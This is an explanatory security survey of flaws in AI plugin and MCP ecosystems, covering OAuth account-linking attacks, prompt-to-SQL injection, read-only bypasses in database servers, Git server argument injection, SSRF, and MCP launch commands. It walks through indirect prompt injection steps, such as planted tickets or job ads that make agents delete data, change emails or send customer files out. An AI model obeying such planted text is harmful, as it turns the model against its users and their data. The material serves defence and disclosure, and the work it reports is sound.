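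Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, trace the problem to a reversal of roles. In ordinary OAuth, a trusted company issues codes and less trusted apps ask for them. On an integration platform, the trusted company asks for the codes, and any developer who publishes an app can run a service that issues them. The platform must therefore keep track of which app issued each code. An attack that the paper calls cross-app OAuth account takeover works when it fails to do so:

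1. The victim starts connecting the attacker's app, which looks harmless.
2. The platform sends the victim's browser to the app's login page with a state value, which the platform associates with the attacker's app.
3. The attacker's page forwards the browser to the login page of an honest service, such as Dropbox, and keeps the same state value.
4. If the victim has connected Dropbox to the platform before, Dropbox may issue a code without asking again. The browser carries the code back to the platform.
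5. The platform looks up the state value and sends the code to the attacker's app for exchange. The attacker can then use it to connect the victim's Dropbox to their own account on the platform.

This attack works even if the redirect address is one that Dropbox has registered and the state value is random and tied to the victim's session. PKCE doesn't stop it either, because the attacker's page can insert a hash from a login the attacker started separately.

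Some platforms instead identify the app by the redirect address, which allows cross-app request forgery. The attacker's app redirects the victim's browser to a legitimate app's address with a code for the attacker's own account on that app. If the legitimate app is a storage service, for example, the victim's platform account becomes linked to the attacker's storage account, and the attacker can read whatever the victim saves to it.

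The same fix stops both attacks. The platform gives every app a unique ID, records it with the state value, includes it in the redirect address, and stops the login if the ID in the address doesn't match the recorded one. The paper covers 18 platforms that let outside developers publish apps. Eleven were open to account takeover and another five to request forgery. The two secure ones, Zapier and IFTTT, already had this check.

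The 2024 talk also described session fixation, which affected 16 of the 25 platforms. The attacker starts connecting a service to their own account on the platform, then sends the unfinished login to the victim. If the victim completes it, the platform links the victim's service to the attacker's account.

The table compares these attacks with Salt's three findings by the accounts that end up linked.

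| Fault | Question the software failed to check | Platform account | Connected account |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluginLab | Is the person requesting the code logged in as this member? | Attacker's | Victim's |
| Kesem AI | Is this redirect address registered? | Attacker's | Victim's |
| ChatGPT plugin installation | Did this user start the installation? | Victim's | Attacker's |
| Cross-app request forgery | Did the code come from the app the user chose? | Victim's | Attacker's |
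| Cross-app account takeover | Did the code come from the app the user chose? | Attacker's | Victim's |
| Session fixation | Did the same user start and finish the login? | Attacker's | Victim's |

ChatGPT's forced installation belongs to the same class as cross-app request forgery. In both, the attacker supplies a code for their own account, and the victim's platform account accepts it. In session fixation, the attacker also sends the victim an unfinished login, but the victim supplies the access, so the attack is usually more damaging. Kesem AI's flaw has the same outcome as cross-app account takeover, although the missing check was on the plugin's side. PluginLab's flaw was an authentication failure that could have occurred on any website.

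One case in the USENIX paper shows why a random state value may not be enough. A large language model platform, which Luo and colleagues don't name, issued no state value when users connected plugins. After the researchers reported this, the platform's engineers added a mandatory one. The platform then checked that the user had started connecting a plugin, but not which plugin, so request forgery still worked until a second fix.

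### How the platforms responded

The most serious case was Microsoft Power Automate. With one click from a victim, an attacker could read the victim's Outlook email or secrets stored in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The attack worked on anyone logged in to Microsoft in their browser, whether or not they used Power Automate. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2023-36019, was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. A Microsoft employee later said the company had "ripped apart, rearchitected the whole connectors ecosystem" in response.

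The damage could be that severe because platforms usually hold broad permissions. Luo and colleagues observe that being able to read, send and delete someone's email is practically the same as taking over the account. They demonstrated the attacks with their own test accounts and apps, and never published the apps in a marketplace.

By November 2024, the researchers had notified all 16 vulnerable platforms in the USENIX paper and waited more than 120 days. Nine had fixed the problem, two were working on a fix, and five had not responded. Three of the nine had only added an extra consent screen, which protects users only if they recognise and reject a malicious app.

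### The same faults in services for AI agents

Many companies that build AI agents now leave OAuth to a specialist service, which stores the access tokens for all their users. As with PluginLab, which did a similar job for ChatGPT plugins, one fault in such a service can expose the customers of many developers. *Back to the Future*, a 2025 Black Hat talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues, reported 16 faults across seven of these services, two of them Microsoft's. At the time of the talk, the vendors had fixed eight faults and were fixing a ninth, and the other seven remained open.

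Six of the 16 faults were a new form of cross-app account takeover, in which one developer's agent steals a code meant for another's. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an outsider could get into an agent restricted to a company's staff by posing as an employee who had clicked one link, a flaw Microsoft fixed. Three more faults arose because a service used a single registration with an app such as Dropbox for every agent it supported. Dropbox couldn't tell the agents apart, so a user who had approved one had in effect approved them all, including an attacker's. Registering each agent separately fixes this.

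Five of the faults were session fixation. To prevent it, the service can send the browser back to the agent's website after the login, where the website confirms that the current user is the one who began the login. This is harder when the agent runs inside a messaging app, because the browser can't easily return to the conversation. In that case, Microsoft has the user copy a PIN into the chat. The extra redirect can also create a new vulnerability if an attacker can choose its destination. This caused the last two faults, both at Microsoft. The defence is again to require the full address to match exactly. Arcade, an affected vendor, says its fix ties each login to a verified user session without the user noticing.

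Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, raised the number of vendors known to be susceptible to session fixation to 40. Of the 27 Android apps in which they had verified account linking, 23 were vulnerable. They found that most developers check the state value correctly, but the value may identify only the login in progress. If an attacker started that login, a victim can complete it and every check will still pass. Amazon was among the companies that adopted their fixes, which it used in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building agents.

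The published OAuth rules did not rule this out. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that Luo co-wrote, would close the gap by requiring the software that requests access to ensure that the same user starts and completes a login. It was still a working draft in July 2026.

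## Database plugins that ran SQL written by the model

The login flaws gave attackers access to one account at a time. A database plugin, however, usually connects with one set of credentials that gives access to every user's records, and many such plugins let the model write the SQL.

### SQL injection and its usual repair

Suppose Mailroom keeps an index of Dana's messages in a database, and its `search_messages` tool takes a sender's name. Mailroom's code pastes the name into a ready-made query:

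```sql
SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE sender = 'Priya Nair'
```

The quotation marks tell the database where the name begins and ends. Now Dana looks for emails from Sean O'Brien:

```sql
SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE sender = 'Sean O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so it reads the name as "Sean O", tries to parse the rest as SQL, and returns an error. The only harm here is a failed search. In SQL injection, an attacker deliberately supplies a quotation mark followed by text that continues the query as valid SQL, and the database runs it with the plugin's permissions.

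The standard repair is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the value separately:

```sql
SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE sender = $1
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the sender's name, so it treats an apostrophe in the name as ordinary text. If someone submitted a whole SQL command as the name, the database would search for a sender with that name and find no match.

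An SQL placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or database, so a plugin that lets the caller choose a table has to check the name against a list of permitted names.

Parameterized queries also require a developer to write the command in advance. Dana might ask which supplier has written most often about the Lisbon lease since the landlord changed, and no developer will have prepared a query for that. The easy solution is a tool that accepts a complete SQL statement from the model, which OWASP warned against in 2023. Such a tool has no fixed command with a placeholder for a value.

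Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) notes that running any SQL a user supplies would itself be a vulnerability in an ordinary web application, but that AI agents often need tools this open-ended. The plugin or the database therefore has to limit what a statement can do, whoever wrote it.

### Prompt-to-SQL injection in 2023

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the model is the only safeguard. They did the work in 2023, with that year's models. Their test site listed job advertisements and had a chatbot built with LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. For each question, LangChain asked the model to write a query, ran it on the database, and had the model put the results into words. One version of the chatbot could run only one query per question, and another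 could run several. Both used a database account that could read and change everything.

With LangChain's standard instructions, the chatbot deleted the table of users, changed somebody's phone number and listed everyone's details when the researchers simply asked it to. The phone number request was in plain English, so an attacker didn't need to know SQL.

The researchers then added rules to the model's instructions. One told it never to change data. The model refused a blunt request to delete a table, but complied when the message also contained an invented record of it having already done so. Another told it to return only the current user's records, but the researchers got another user's records just by claiming to be that user.

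In each of the last two attacks, the researchers put instructions in a job advertisement rather than in the attacker's own chat. The chatbot read them when an ordinary user asked about jobs. One advertisement made it answer that there were no jobs. The other made it replace a named user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over that account, and then answer the original question without mentioning the change.

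Pedro and colleagues tried the attacks on seven models. Two, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run the version with several queries. Both attacks on the rules worked on the other five (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna), as did the false answer about jobs. GPT-4 was the most resistant. Misleading it took more elaborate prompts, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the email attack on it. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then revealed the attack in their answers or kept repeating the update. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, not to detection of the attack.

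### Four defences

The study proposed four defences and tried them on a copy of an online bookshop with about two million reviews.

**Restricted permissions.** The chatbot connects through its own read-only database account, while the rest of the site keeps a separate account with full access. The database then rejects any attempt to delete a table, whatever SQL the model writes.

**Query rewriting.** Code outside the model replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query that selects only the current user's rows. If Mailroom did this, a request for every subject line in a shared index would become:

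```sql
SELECT subject FROM (SELECT * FROM messages WHERE owner = 'dana') AS own_messages
```

The model can still query the whole table, but the query now returns only Dana's messages. This protection depends on the rewriting code recognising every way a query can refer to the table.

An application can preload the user's own records into the prompt before the conversation starts, so the chatbot doesn't need to query the database for them. This works for an address and a few orders, but it becomes slow and expensive with large amounts of data.

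A guard model is a second model that reads the query results and stops the process if they seem to contain instructions. An attacker can try to mislead the guard too, so the researchers call it a partial mitigation.

The table gives each attack's success rate over 30 runs with GPT-3.5 without any of these defences, and lists the defences that stopped it.

| Attack | One query per question | Several queries | Defences that stopped it |
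|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| Change a user's record | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| List all users' details | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloaded data |
| Delete a table despite a rule against it | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloaded data |
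| Planted text gives a false answer | 100% | 60% | Guard model |
| Planted text changes a user's email address | Not possible | 100% | Restricted permissions, guard model |

The four defences together covered all seven attacks, but no single one did. Rewriting a query took about 2 milliseconds, and preloading took less than 1. The guard took about 0.4 seconds, adding 8% to 20% to the response time.

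These results are encouraging but narrow, because nobody redesigned the attacks to get past the defences. I would trust restricted permissions and query rewriting more than the guard, since neither relies on a model's judgement.

Pedro and colleagues write that permissions apply to whole tables, so a read-only account can still read other users' rows. PostgreSQL, the database they used, can also restrict an account to particular rows, but the application then has to tell the database which user is asking, in a way that SQL from the model can't alter.

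### Newer models resist the old prompts

The success rates from 2023 no longer describe current models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on newer models, without success. Their August 2026 paper on classic web vulnerabilities in applications that use language models, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, reports that telling a model to ignore its previous instructions was no longer enough.

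That is progress, but it doesn't make an open SQL tool safe. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian didn't try to improve the old prompts, and their main experiment tested web requests, not SQL. In that experiment, a planted review misled one of the seven models, Llama 3.3, in all ten trials, even though the model's instructions listed the only addresses it was allowed to fetch. A model can also refuse only what looks wrong, and an attacker can present a harmful deletion as routine cleanup.

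More broadly, they find that the model usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. For SQL, they still recommend parameterized queries wherever a user's value goes into a fixed command. Where the model writes the command, they recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a check that parses the statement and rejects destructive operations.

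### The Postgres server's read-only transaction

Anthropic published a set of reference MCP servers, example programs that show developers how the protocol works. One of them connected AI applications to PostgreSQL databases. Its `query` tool accepted any SQL statement but was supposed to prevent it from changing data. This restriction was meant to let a company, for instance, have an agent answer questions about customer transactions without the risk of it altering them.

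The server relied on a read-only transaction to keep that promise. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and in a read-only one PostgreSQL refuses to change data. According to Datadog Security Labs, each call went like this:

1. The server took a database connection from a pool, a set of open connections that it reused between calls.
2. It told PostgreSQL to begin a read-only transaction.
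3. It sent the SQL text from the tool call, exactly as it had arrived.
4. It told PostgreSQL to roll back the transaction, which closes it and undoes any changes made inside it.
5. It put the connection back in the pool.

If the text in step 3 was a single command to delete a table, PostgreSQL rejected it. But the function that sent the text accepted several statements at once, separated by semicolons, so an attacker could begin with an ordinary command that closes the transaction. PostgreSQL then left read-only mode and ran the remaining statements, including any that deleted data. By step 4 there was no transaction left to roll back, so PostgreSQL gave a warning and the data stayed deleted.

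The server ran untrusted SQL on the same connection that held the read-only restriction, so the SQL could end the read-only transaction and remove the restriction. Although the tool was designed to run arbitrary queries, this was still an injection flaw because callers were not permitted to end the transaction around those queries.

### Which repair holds

The simplest repair is to give the server a database account with no right to change data. An attacker can still close the transaction, but any attempt to change data then fails. Datadog Security Labs recommends this in every case, but calls it only a partial mitigation because the server reuses its connections. A caller who has left the transaction can change a setting that also applies to whoever uses the connection next. Datadog demonstrated this with a time limit of one millisecond. Other people's queries on that connection would fail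 if they took longer, until the server replaced it.

Datadog's own patch sends the SQL as a prepared statement. PostgreSQL allows only one command in a prepared statement, so nothing can follow a command that closes the transaction. The patch also discards the connection after each call, so no changed setting can reach another user.

The patch uses the mechanism for parameterized queries, but only to limit each query to one statement. It passes an empty list of values because the model has written the entire statement.

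Both repairs are worth making, but the restricted account matters more for protecting data because it still works if another mistake in the plugin's code defeats the patch. Neither repair stops an SQL statement from reading more data than it should. In the case of Supabase, a hosted database service, the SQL was valid but ran with overly broad access.

### The SQLite server and the planted ticket

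In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported a more familiar flaw in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a small database that stores its data in a single file. Its report, *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, describes code that joined unchecked input to an SQL statement and ran the result, as Mailroom did with Sean O'Brien's name.

Trend Micro illustrated the danger with an invented customer support system, in which an AI agent uses the SQLite server to handle tickets:

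1. An attacker submits a ticket through a public web form. Part of its text is SQL that completes the ticket and creates another one.
2. The server stores both. The extra ticket contains instructions for an AI model and has the status "open", so it bypasses a safety check that applies to "pending" tickets.
3. Later, a support engineer or an automated process asks the agent to go through the open tickets.
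4. The agent reads the planted instructions as part of a normal ticket and follows them. It uses its email tool to send a file of customer data to the attacker.

The attacker never accesses the email tool and may have left long before the agent uses it. Trend Micro compares this with stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a malicious script in a website's database and a visitor's browser later loads and runs it.

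The attack might have worked without SQL injection. Any support system stores text from strangers, and Pedro and colleagues planted instructions in a database by submitting job advertisements through an ordinary form. The injection let the attacker change the ticket's status and bypass the check. Without it, the ticket would have remained pending and gone through the check, which might or might not have recognised the instructions. Fixing the SQL would therefore prevent the bypass, but the agent would still trust stored text and be able to send email without approval. Trend Micro also recommends limiting powerful tools and requiring approval before an agent uses them.

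Its suggested fix lets the caller pass values as parameters, separate from the query, and rejects any query that contains a semicolon. But the caller still supplies the query. If the model writes a ticket's text into the query itself, the parameters give no protection and only the semicolon ban remains. That ban would also reject a harmless ticket with a semicolon in its text. A dedicated tool for creating tickets, with a fixed command and a parameter for each field, would be safer.

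### The dispute over retired reference code

Anthropic archived both servers on 29 May 2025, leaving the code public but no longer maintained. When Trend Micro reported the SQLite flaw on 11 June, Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and the flaw was "out of scope", and it planned no patch.

Anthropic had a reasonable case. Trend Micro acknowledges that the code was clearly labelled as a reference implementation and not intended for production. People who publish examples can't maintain every copy, and a developer who connects a copy to a customer database has ignored that warning.

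Trend Micro replies that the warning didn't stop people from copying the code. Developers had copied the repository more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, and a fix to the original would not have reached those copies automatically. Trend Micro thinks many of them are probably in production, but gives no count. The number of copies may overstate interest in the SQLite server, because GitHub counts copies of a whole repository and Anthropic kept several reference servers in this one.

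Firmer figures are available for the Postgres server. In August 2025, after its retirement, the package was still being downloaded 21,000 times a week from npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and about 1,000 times a week from Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run programs. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so these aren't counts of users, but the vulnerable version was still in circulation.

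The history of that flaw also weakens Anthropic's position. A researcher reported it through the vulnerability-reporting service HackerOne on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog found it independently and reported it, with a patch, on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor and maintained its own copy of the server, released the fix the day it received it. Anthropic added a fix to its source code on 29 May, the day it archived the server, but had not released a corrected package when Datadog published its findings.

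Labelling the SQLite server's code as an example was enough to warn developers, and Trend Micro reported the flaw only after the server was retired. The label is a weaker excuse for the Postgres server, because Anthropic had a fix ready and releasing it would have protected people who installed the latest version. People who run modified copies have to repair them themselves. Neither Trend Micro nor Datadog reports that anyone has used the flaws against a real database.

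### Akamai's findings on other database servers

The same kinds of mistake appeared in servers that companies and open-source projects offered for real use. Akamai, a web infrastructure and security company, used an automated tool with AI support to review how about 300 official MCP servers communicated with their backends. In 2026 it described flaws in three MCP servers for databases. Akamai calls these three representative of a wider problem, so three in 300 is not the failure rate.

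Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data quickly. Its MCP server had more protection than most: it verified each user's identity, assigned a clearance level and checked every query before running it. But the tool took the database name as a separate parameter, and the server added that name to the front of the query without checking it, so anyone who controlled the name could put SQL in it. The query checker missed this because it examined only the first part of the text. An attacker with access to a connected client could run any command on the database.

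The remedy is to check the database name against a list of databases the caller may use. Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai's report. The US government's vulnerability catalogue, the NVD, published its entry, *CVE-2025-66335* (2026), only on 20 April 2026, so anyone relying on the catalogue for warnings learned of the flaw nearly four months after the patch.

In June 2026 Apache announced another injection flaw in the same server. Kirs (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-66336* that a query for information about the database's structure also included an unchecked database name. The server ran that query without passing on the caller's authorization, so even a valid name could have exposed data the caller had no right to see.

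StarTree's MCP server for Apache Pinot, another analytical database, by default accepted requests over the network without authenticating the sender. Its only check on a query was that it began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading, which can read any table the account can reach. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-49257*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the exposed tools could also create and alter table structures. The server carried out every request with its own credentials, which made it a confused deputy for anyone on the network. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

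StarTree added OAuth two weeks after Akamai contacted it in September 2025, but left it off by default. Versions up to 3.0.1 therefore remained vulnerable unless an administrator turned it on. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026), version 3.1.0 fixed the vulnerability in May 2026. The server now accepts only local connections unless OAuth is enabled, and it parses each query to confirm that it is a single read-only statement.

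The third case involved missing authentication, not SQL injection. A server for Alibaba's managed database service had a tool that searched descriptions of table structures, and anyone who could reach the server could use it without logging in. Table names and layouts help an attacker plan, though they aren't customer records. Alibaba told Akamai in November 2025 that it would not fix the issue. In July 2026, it published a vulnerability record itself, GCVE's *CVE-2026-9680* (2026), which gives a moderate severity score of 5.8 and lists no known exploitation.

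### Read-only checks that miss a statement

Checking only the start of a query is a common mistake. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes another database server whose read-only mode checked that the query began with `SELECT` and then, like Anthropic's Postgres server, passed the text to a function that could run several statements. ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, offered a read-only tool that searched the whole query for forbidden terms. Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, found that the list of terms was too weak and that the connection also allowed several statements, so a caller could put a harmful statement after a harmless one.

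Amazon Web Services (AWS) encountered three versions of the problem in September 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that a comment inside a statement could hide a forbidden operation from the check in its MCP server for MySQL. Its Postgres server had an incomplete list of forbidden operations, and AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) warns that crafted SQL could change data in read-only mode.

The most serious flaw was also in the Postgres server. PostgreSQL has a command that passes data to another program on the same machine, and the read-only check could let it through. An attacker who planted that command in content the server processed could run operating system commands on the database's host. The attack needed only one statement, so a limit of one statement per call would not have prevented it.

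These checks fail because SQL offers many ways to express an operation, and a list of forbidden words has to cover all of them. A parser does better because it examines the statement's structure, but it still has to interpret the SQL exactly as the database will. The database avoids this problem because it can check the account's permissions against the operation it is about to perform.

AWS draws the same conclusion about its MySQL server, whose read-only mode it calls "a best-effort safeguard". It says the effective boundary is what the database account is allowed to do. The flaw that allowed operating system commands to run likewise affected only installations where the account was a superuser, with unlimited rights, or had specific permission to run programs. For reading, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) recommends a dedicated account that can connect and read only the parts of the database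 the agent needs, and that uses read-only transactions by default.

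## Plugins that accept commands, file paths and web addresses

Many plugins run programs, open files or fetch web pages rather than query a database. The model supplies the arguments, paths and addresses they use. A stray character in one of these values can change what the backend does, much as an apostrophe can change a SQL query, but each kind of backend needs its own check.

Anthropic's MCP server for Git lacked several of these checks. Git records changes to a folder of files, usually source code. Programmers call this folder a repository, and its `.git` subfolder holds its history and settings. The server lets an AI assistant use Git, for example to save a new version or compare two versions. Cyata, a company that sells security software for AI agents, reported three flaws in the server in the summer of 2025. Unlike the two archived database servers, it was still being maintained by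 Anthropic at the time.

The findings became public in January 2026. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, an attacker could exploit all three flaws through indirect prompt injection, by planting text in a README file or an issue that the assistant would read.

### The Git server ignored its own limit

An administrator could start the server with an option meant to restrict the assistant to one repository. Each tool call also included a repository path, and the server used that path without checking it against the option. The assistant could therefore work on any repository the server could reach. This flaw is CVE-2025-68145.

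The `git_init` tool, which creates a new repository, accepted any folder (CVE-2025-68143). The other tools worked only on existing repositories, which gave some accidental protection because most folders aren't repositories. With `git_init`, an attacker could turn a private folder, such as the one where a programmer keeps login keys for other machines, into a repository and then use the other tools to bring the files' contents into the model's context. The attacker would still need another way to get the contents out, since the Git server couldn't send them directly.

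Cyata also found a way to delete files using only normal Git operations. Git can keep parallel versions of a project, called branches. When a user switches branches, Git removes files that the new branch doesn't contain. An attacker could therefore make a file disappear from the folder by recording it on one branch and switching to another that lacks it. A copy would remain inside `.git`, but a program that needed the file would no longer find it.

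Anthropic removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25. NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* says this was because the server is meant to work only on existing repositories. A path check would have made the tool safer, but removing it was the better fix because the server didn't need it. The server did not enforce the limit until version 2025.12.18.

### How to check a path

Suppose Mailroom gains a tool for saving attachments that should write only to the folder `/home/dana/lease`. Checking that the requested path begins with those characters is not enough. That check accepts `/home/dana/lease/../payroll`, in which the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file ends up in Dana's payroll folder. It also accepts `/home/dana/lease-private`, a different folder whose name starts the same way. Nor does it catch symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to another place on the disk. A link inside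 the lease folder can lead out of it even though the path looks correct.

The code therefore has to work out where a path really leads before comparing it with anything:

```python
allowed = Path("/home/dana/lease").resolve()
wanted = Path(requested_path).resolve()
if not wanted.is_relative_to(allowed):
    raise ValueError("Outside the permitted folder")
```

Here `resolve()` follows any links and removes the dots, and `is_relative_to()` compares whole folder names, so `lease-private` no longer passes as `lease`. Anthropic's fix uses the same method. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server now resolves both the configured repository and the requested path, following symbolic links, and checks that the path is inside the repository.

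That check covered the repository's location but not the list of file paths passed to `git_add`, the tool that selects files for the next saved version. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) reports that a path containing two dots could still add a file from outside the repository, and later steps could then upload it with the rest of the project. Anthropic fixed this in version 2026.1.14.

### An argument that Git read as an option

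The third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, involved command-line options rather than folders. Command-line programs accept ordinary values, such as the name of a version, and options, which change how the program behaves and usually begin with a dash. The `git_diff` tool passed its `target` parameter, the version to compare, to Git without checking it, so Git treated any text that began with a dash as an option.

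One of Git's options writes the list of differences to a file instead of displaying it. Cyata used this option to overwrite a file of its choice. The list was usually empty, so this erased the file's contents. The `git_checkout` tool, which switches between versions, also passed its argument to Git without checking it.

This is argument injection. It differs from command injection, in which a shell (the program that interprets typed commands) runs part of a value as a separate command. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53107* (2025) describes an example in another developer's Git server, which put the name of a new branch into a shell command. The shell ran a second command hidden in the name. A developer can prevent command injection by starting Git without a shell and passing each argument separately. Argument injection still works because Git itself interprets the dash.

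Checking the type of `target` would not have helped either, since an option and a version name are both text. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the repaired server rejects any value that begins with a dash, then uses Git to confirm that the value names something in the repository's history. The second check is more thorough because it tests for what the value should be, but it still needs the first because it passes the value to Git, which could treat it as an option. Git's manual warns of this risk and recommends a marker for the end of the options.

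Git's own developers had earlier made a similar mistake in Git's *shell*. According to the note on the repair, a repository name beginning with a dash could produce a confusing error or let a remote user open an interactive program on the server. The developers decided to reject such names.

### Why a file system server made the flaws worse

On their own, the flaws let an attacker read, overwrite and delete files. Cyata found that they could also lead to code execution if the assistant had a second tool that wrote files. Anthropic offers a file system server that can write files, and AI code editors often have this ability built in.

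Cyata first tried Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before it saves a version. This failed because a hook runs only if its file is marked as executable, and neither the file system server nor the editors could mark it. Git's filters don't have this requirement. A filter is a command in the repository's settings that Git runs on a file when someone selects that file for the next version. The settings are plain text, so any tool that can write text can add a filter.

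In the attack, the Git server created a repository in a folder where the assistant could write. The file system server then added settings that specified the attacker's command, along with a file to trigger it. When the Git server selected that file, Git ran the command.

This required both servers, because the file system server could write the filter settings but only the Git server could trigger the filter, and it couldn't write one itself. Someone who reviewed the file system server alone would have found a tool that writes text files, as described. Combining WebPilot and Zapier was dangerous for much the same reason.

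Removing `git_init` blocks the attack as Cyata carried it out. It probably doesn't protect an existing repository if the file system server can write to its `.git` folder, because an attacker could add the filter there. Denying that server access to `.git` folders is therefore safer. Cyata advises companies to review which servers they run together and to look for `.git` folders in unexpected places.

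Cyata writes that the flaws worked on any configuration. This is true of reading and overwriting files, but running commands required the second tool. Cyata says most setups had such a tool, though some of these ways of running commands have since become more restricted. Cyata describes its own tests and reports no attacks on real users.

### Six months from report to repair

Cyata first reported the unchecked paths on 24 June 2025. The report was marked "informative" the next day, meaning it didn't call for a fix. On 6 July, Cyata sent a second report describing the argument injection and the way to run commands. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September, but the last repairs and the three CVE entries came only on 17 December. Anthropic should not have needed the second report, because an option that fails to confine the assistant to one repository as intended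 is a security flaw even if no one has yet used it to run code.

The severity ratings depend on the version of the standard scoring system. The Hacker News (2026) lists the argument injection at 8.1 out of 10 and the ignored limit at 7.1 under version 3, both rated "high". Under version 4 they drop to 6.4 and 6.3, both "medium". Version 4 scores harm to the vulnerable program separately from harm to the systems around it. For `git_init`, NVD lists no harm to the Git server itself and high potential harm to other systems. The same would be true of many plugin flaws, since a plugin often holds little of value itself but can reach many other systems.

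### Server-side request forgery

A plugin that fetches web pages sends each request from the machine it runs on. That machine may be inside a company's network, where it can reach databases and administration pages that outsiders can't. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets the plugin to request one of these internal addresses. The plugin is again a confused deputy, but this time the attacker exploits its position on the network.

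SSRF is especially serious on cloud machines because of the provider's internal metadata service. Each rented machine can request its own configuration and access tokens from this service, so developers don't have to store passwords on the machine. The service has a fixed address that only the machine itself can reach. If a plugin on that machine will fetch any address, an outsider can use the plugin to request a token too.

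In 2025 Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found that this was possible in ChatGPT. Krut was building a custom GPT, whose actions call web addresses that the builder supplies. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI didn't properly validate these addresses. Krut directed a request to the metadata service of Azure, where ChatGPT was running, and obtained an access token. The token could have given Krut access to cloud infrastructure that OpenAI used, though how much depended on the token's permissions. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly fixed it.

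Krut didn't have to deceive the model, because the builder of a GPT chooses the address and anyone with the right kind of ChatGPT account could be a builder. LibreChat, an open-source program modelled on ChatGPT, had a similar fault in its actions feature. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, LibreChat's default settings placed no restrictions on which services an agent could contact, so agents could reach its internal components.

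### Why matching the text of an address is not enough

Checking that an address isn't empty confirms only that there is something to fetch. Checking it against a list of forbidden addresses is little better if the code only compares text, because it isn't always possible to tell from the text where the request will go. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes three ways around such a check. Two of them involve the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as `example.com` into a numeric address, or redirects, which send a visitor from one address to another.

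| What the attacker does | Why the text passes | What the plugin should do |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an internal address in an unusual notation, such as hexadecimal | It doesn't match the usual form on the list | Convert the address with a well-tested library, then check the result |
| Supplies a public address that redirects to an internal one | The first address is harmless | Check each redirect before following it, or follow none |
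| Changes the DNS record after the check | The name led to a public address when the plugin checked it | Connect to the same numeric address that passed the check |

The guidance concerns MCP clients, which fetch login addresses supplied by servers, but a plugin that fetches pages for a model needs the same protection. The guidance also recommends sending requests through a proxy, a separate program that makes the connection and blocks internal destinations. A proxy can apply this restriction to every plugin that connects through it, so one developer's faulty check does less damage.

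A plugin that needs only two or three websites can allow those and reject all others. Users of a general browsing plugin may want any public page, so its operator can't use such a list, but can run the plugin on a machine that has no access to internal systems and whose cloud identity has few permissions. An attacker who gets a forged request past the checks will then have little to steal.

### MCP's launch command

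Krut's attack started with a setting that OpenAI's servers used without checking it adequately. In April 2026, the security company OX Security criticised MCP itself over a more powerful setting, the command that starts a server.

When an MCP server runs on the same machine as the client, the client can start it as a program and exchange messages through its standard input and output, an arrangement known as stdio. The client needs to know which program to start, so a developer who uses MCP's official software development kit (SDK) writes something like this:

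```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"])
```

The SDK runs any command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after running it. This is harmless when the developer writes the command, but if an application fills it in from a web form, anyone who can submit the form can run programs on the application's machine.

GPT Researcher, an AI research tool, let users enter the command for their own MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, any operating system command entered there would run. After coming across this behaviour, OX looked for other applications that did the same.

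OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several that failed in different ways:

- Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only network connections in its interface, but its servers still accepted stdio. OX altered its own request on the way out and ran a command on Letta's production servers.
- LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, let anyone who could reach an installation submit a launch command without logging in. OX found more than 915 installations exposed to the internet.
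- Flowise permitted only certain programs and removed special characters. One of the permitted programs had an option for running another command, so OX got past the restriction with argument injection.
- Windsurf, an AI code editor, let its agent edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. Hidden instructions from a website could make the agent add an entry, and Windsurf ran the new command at once.

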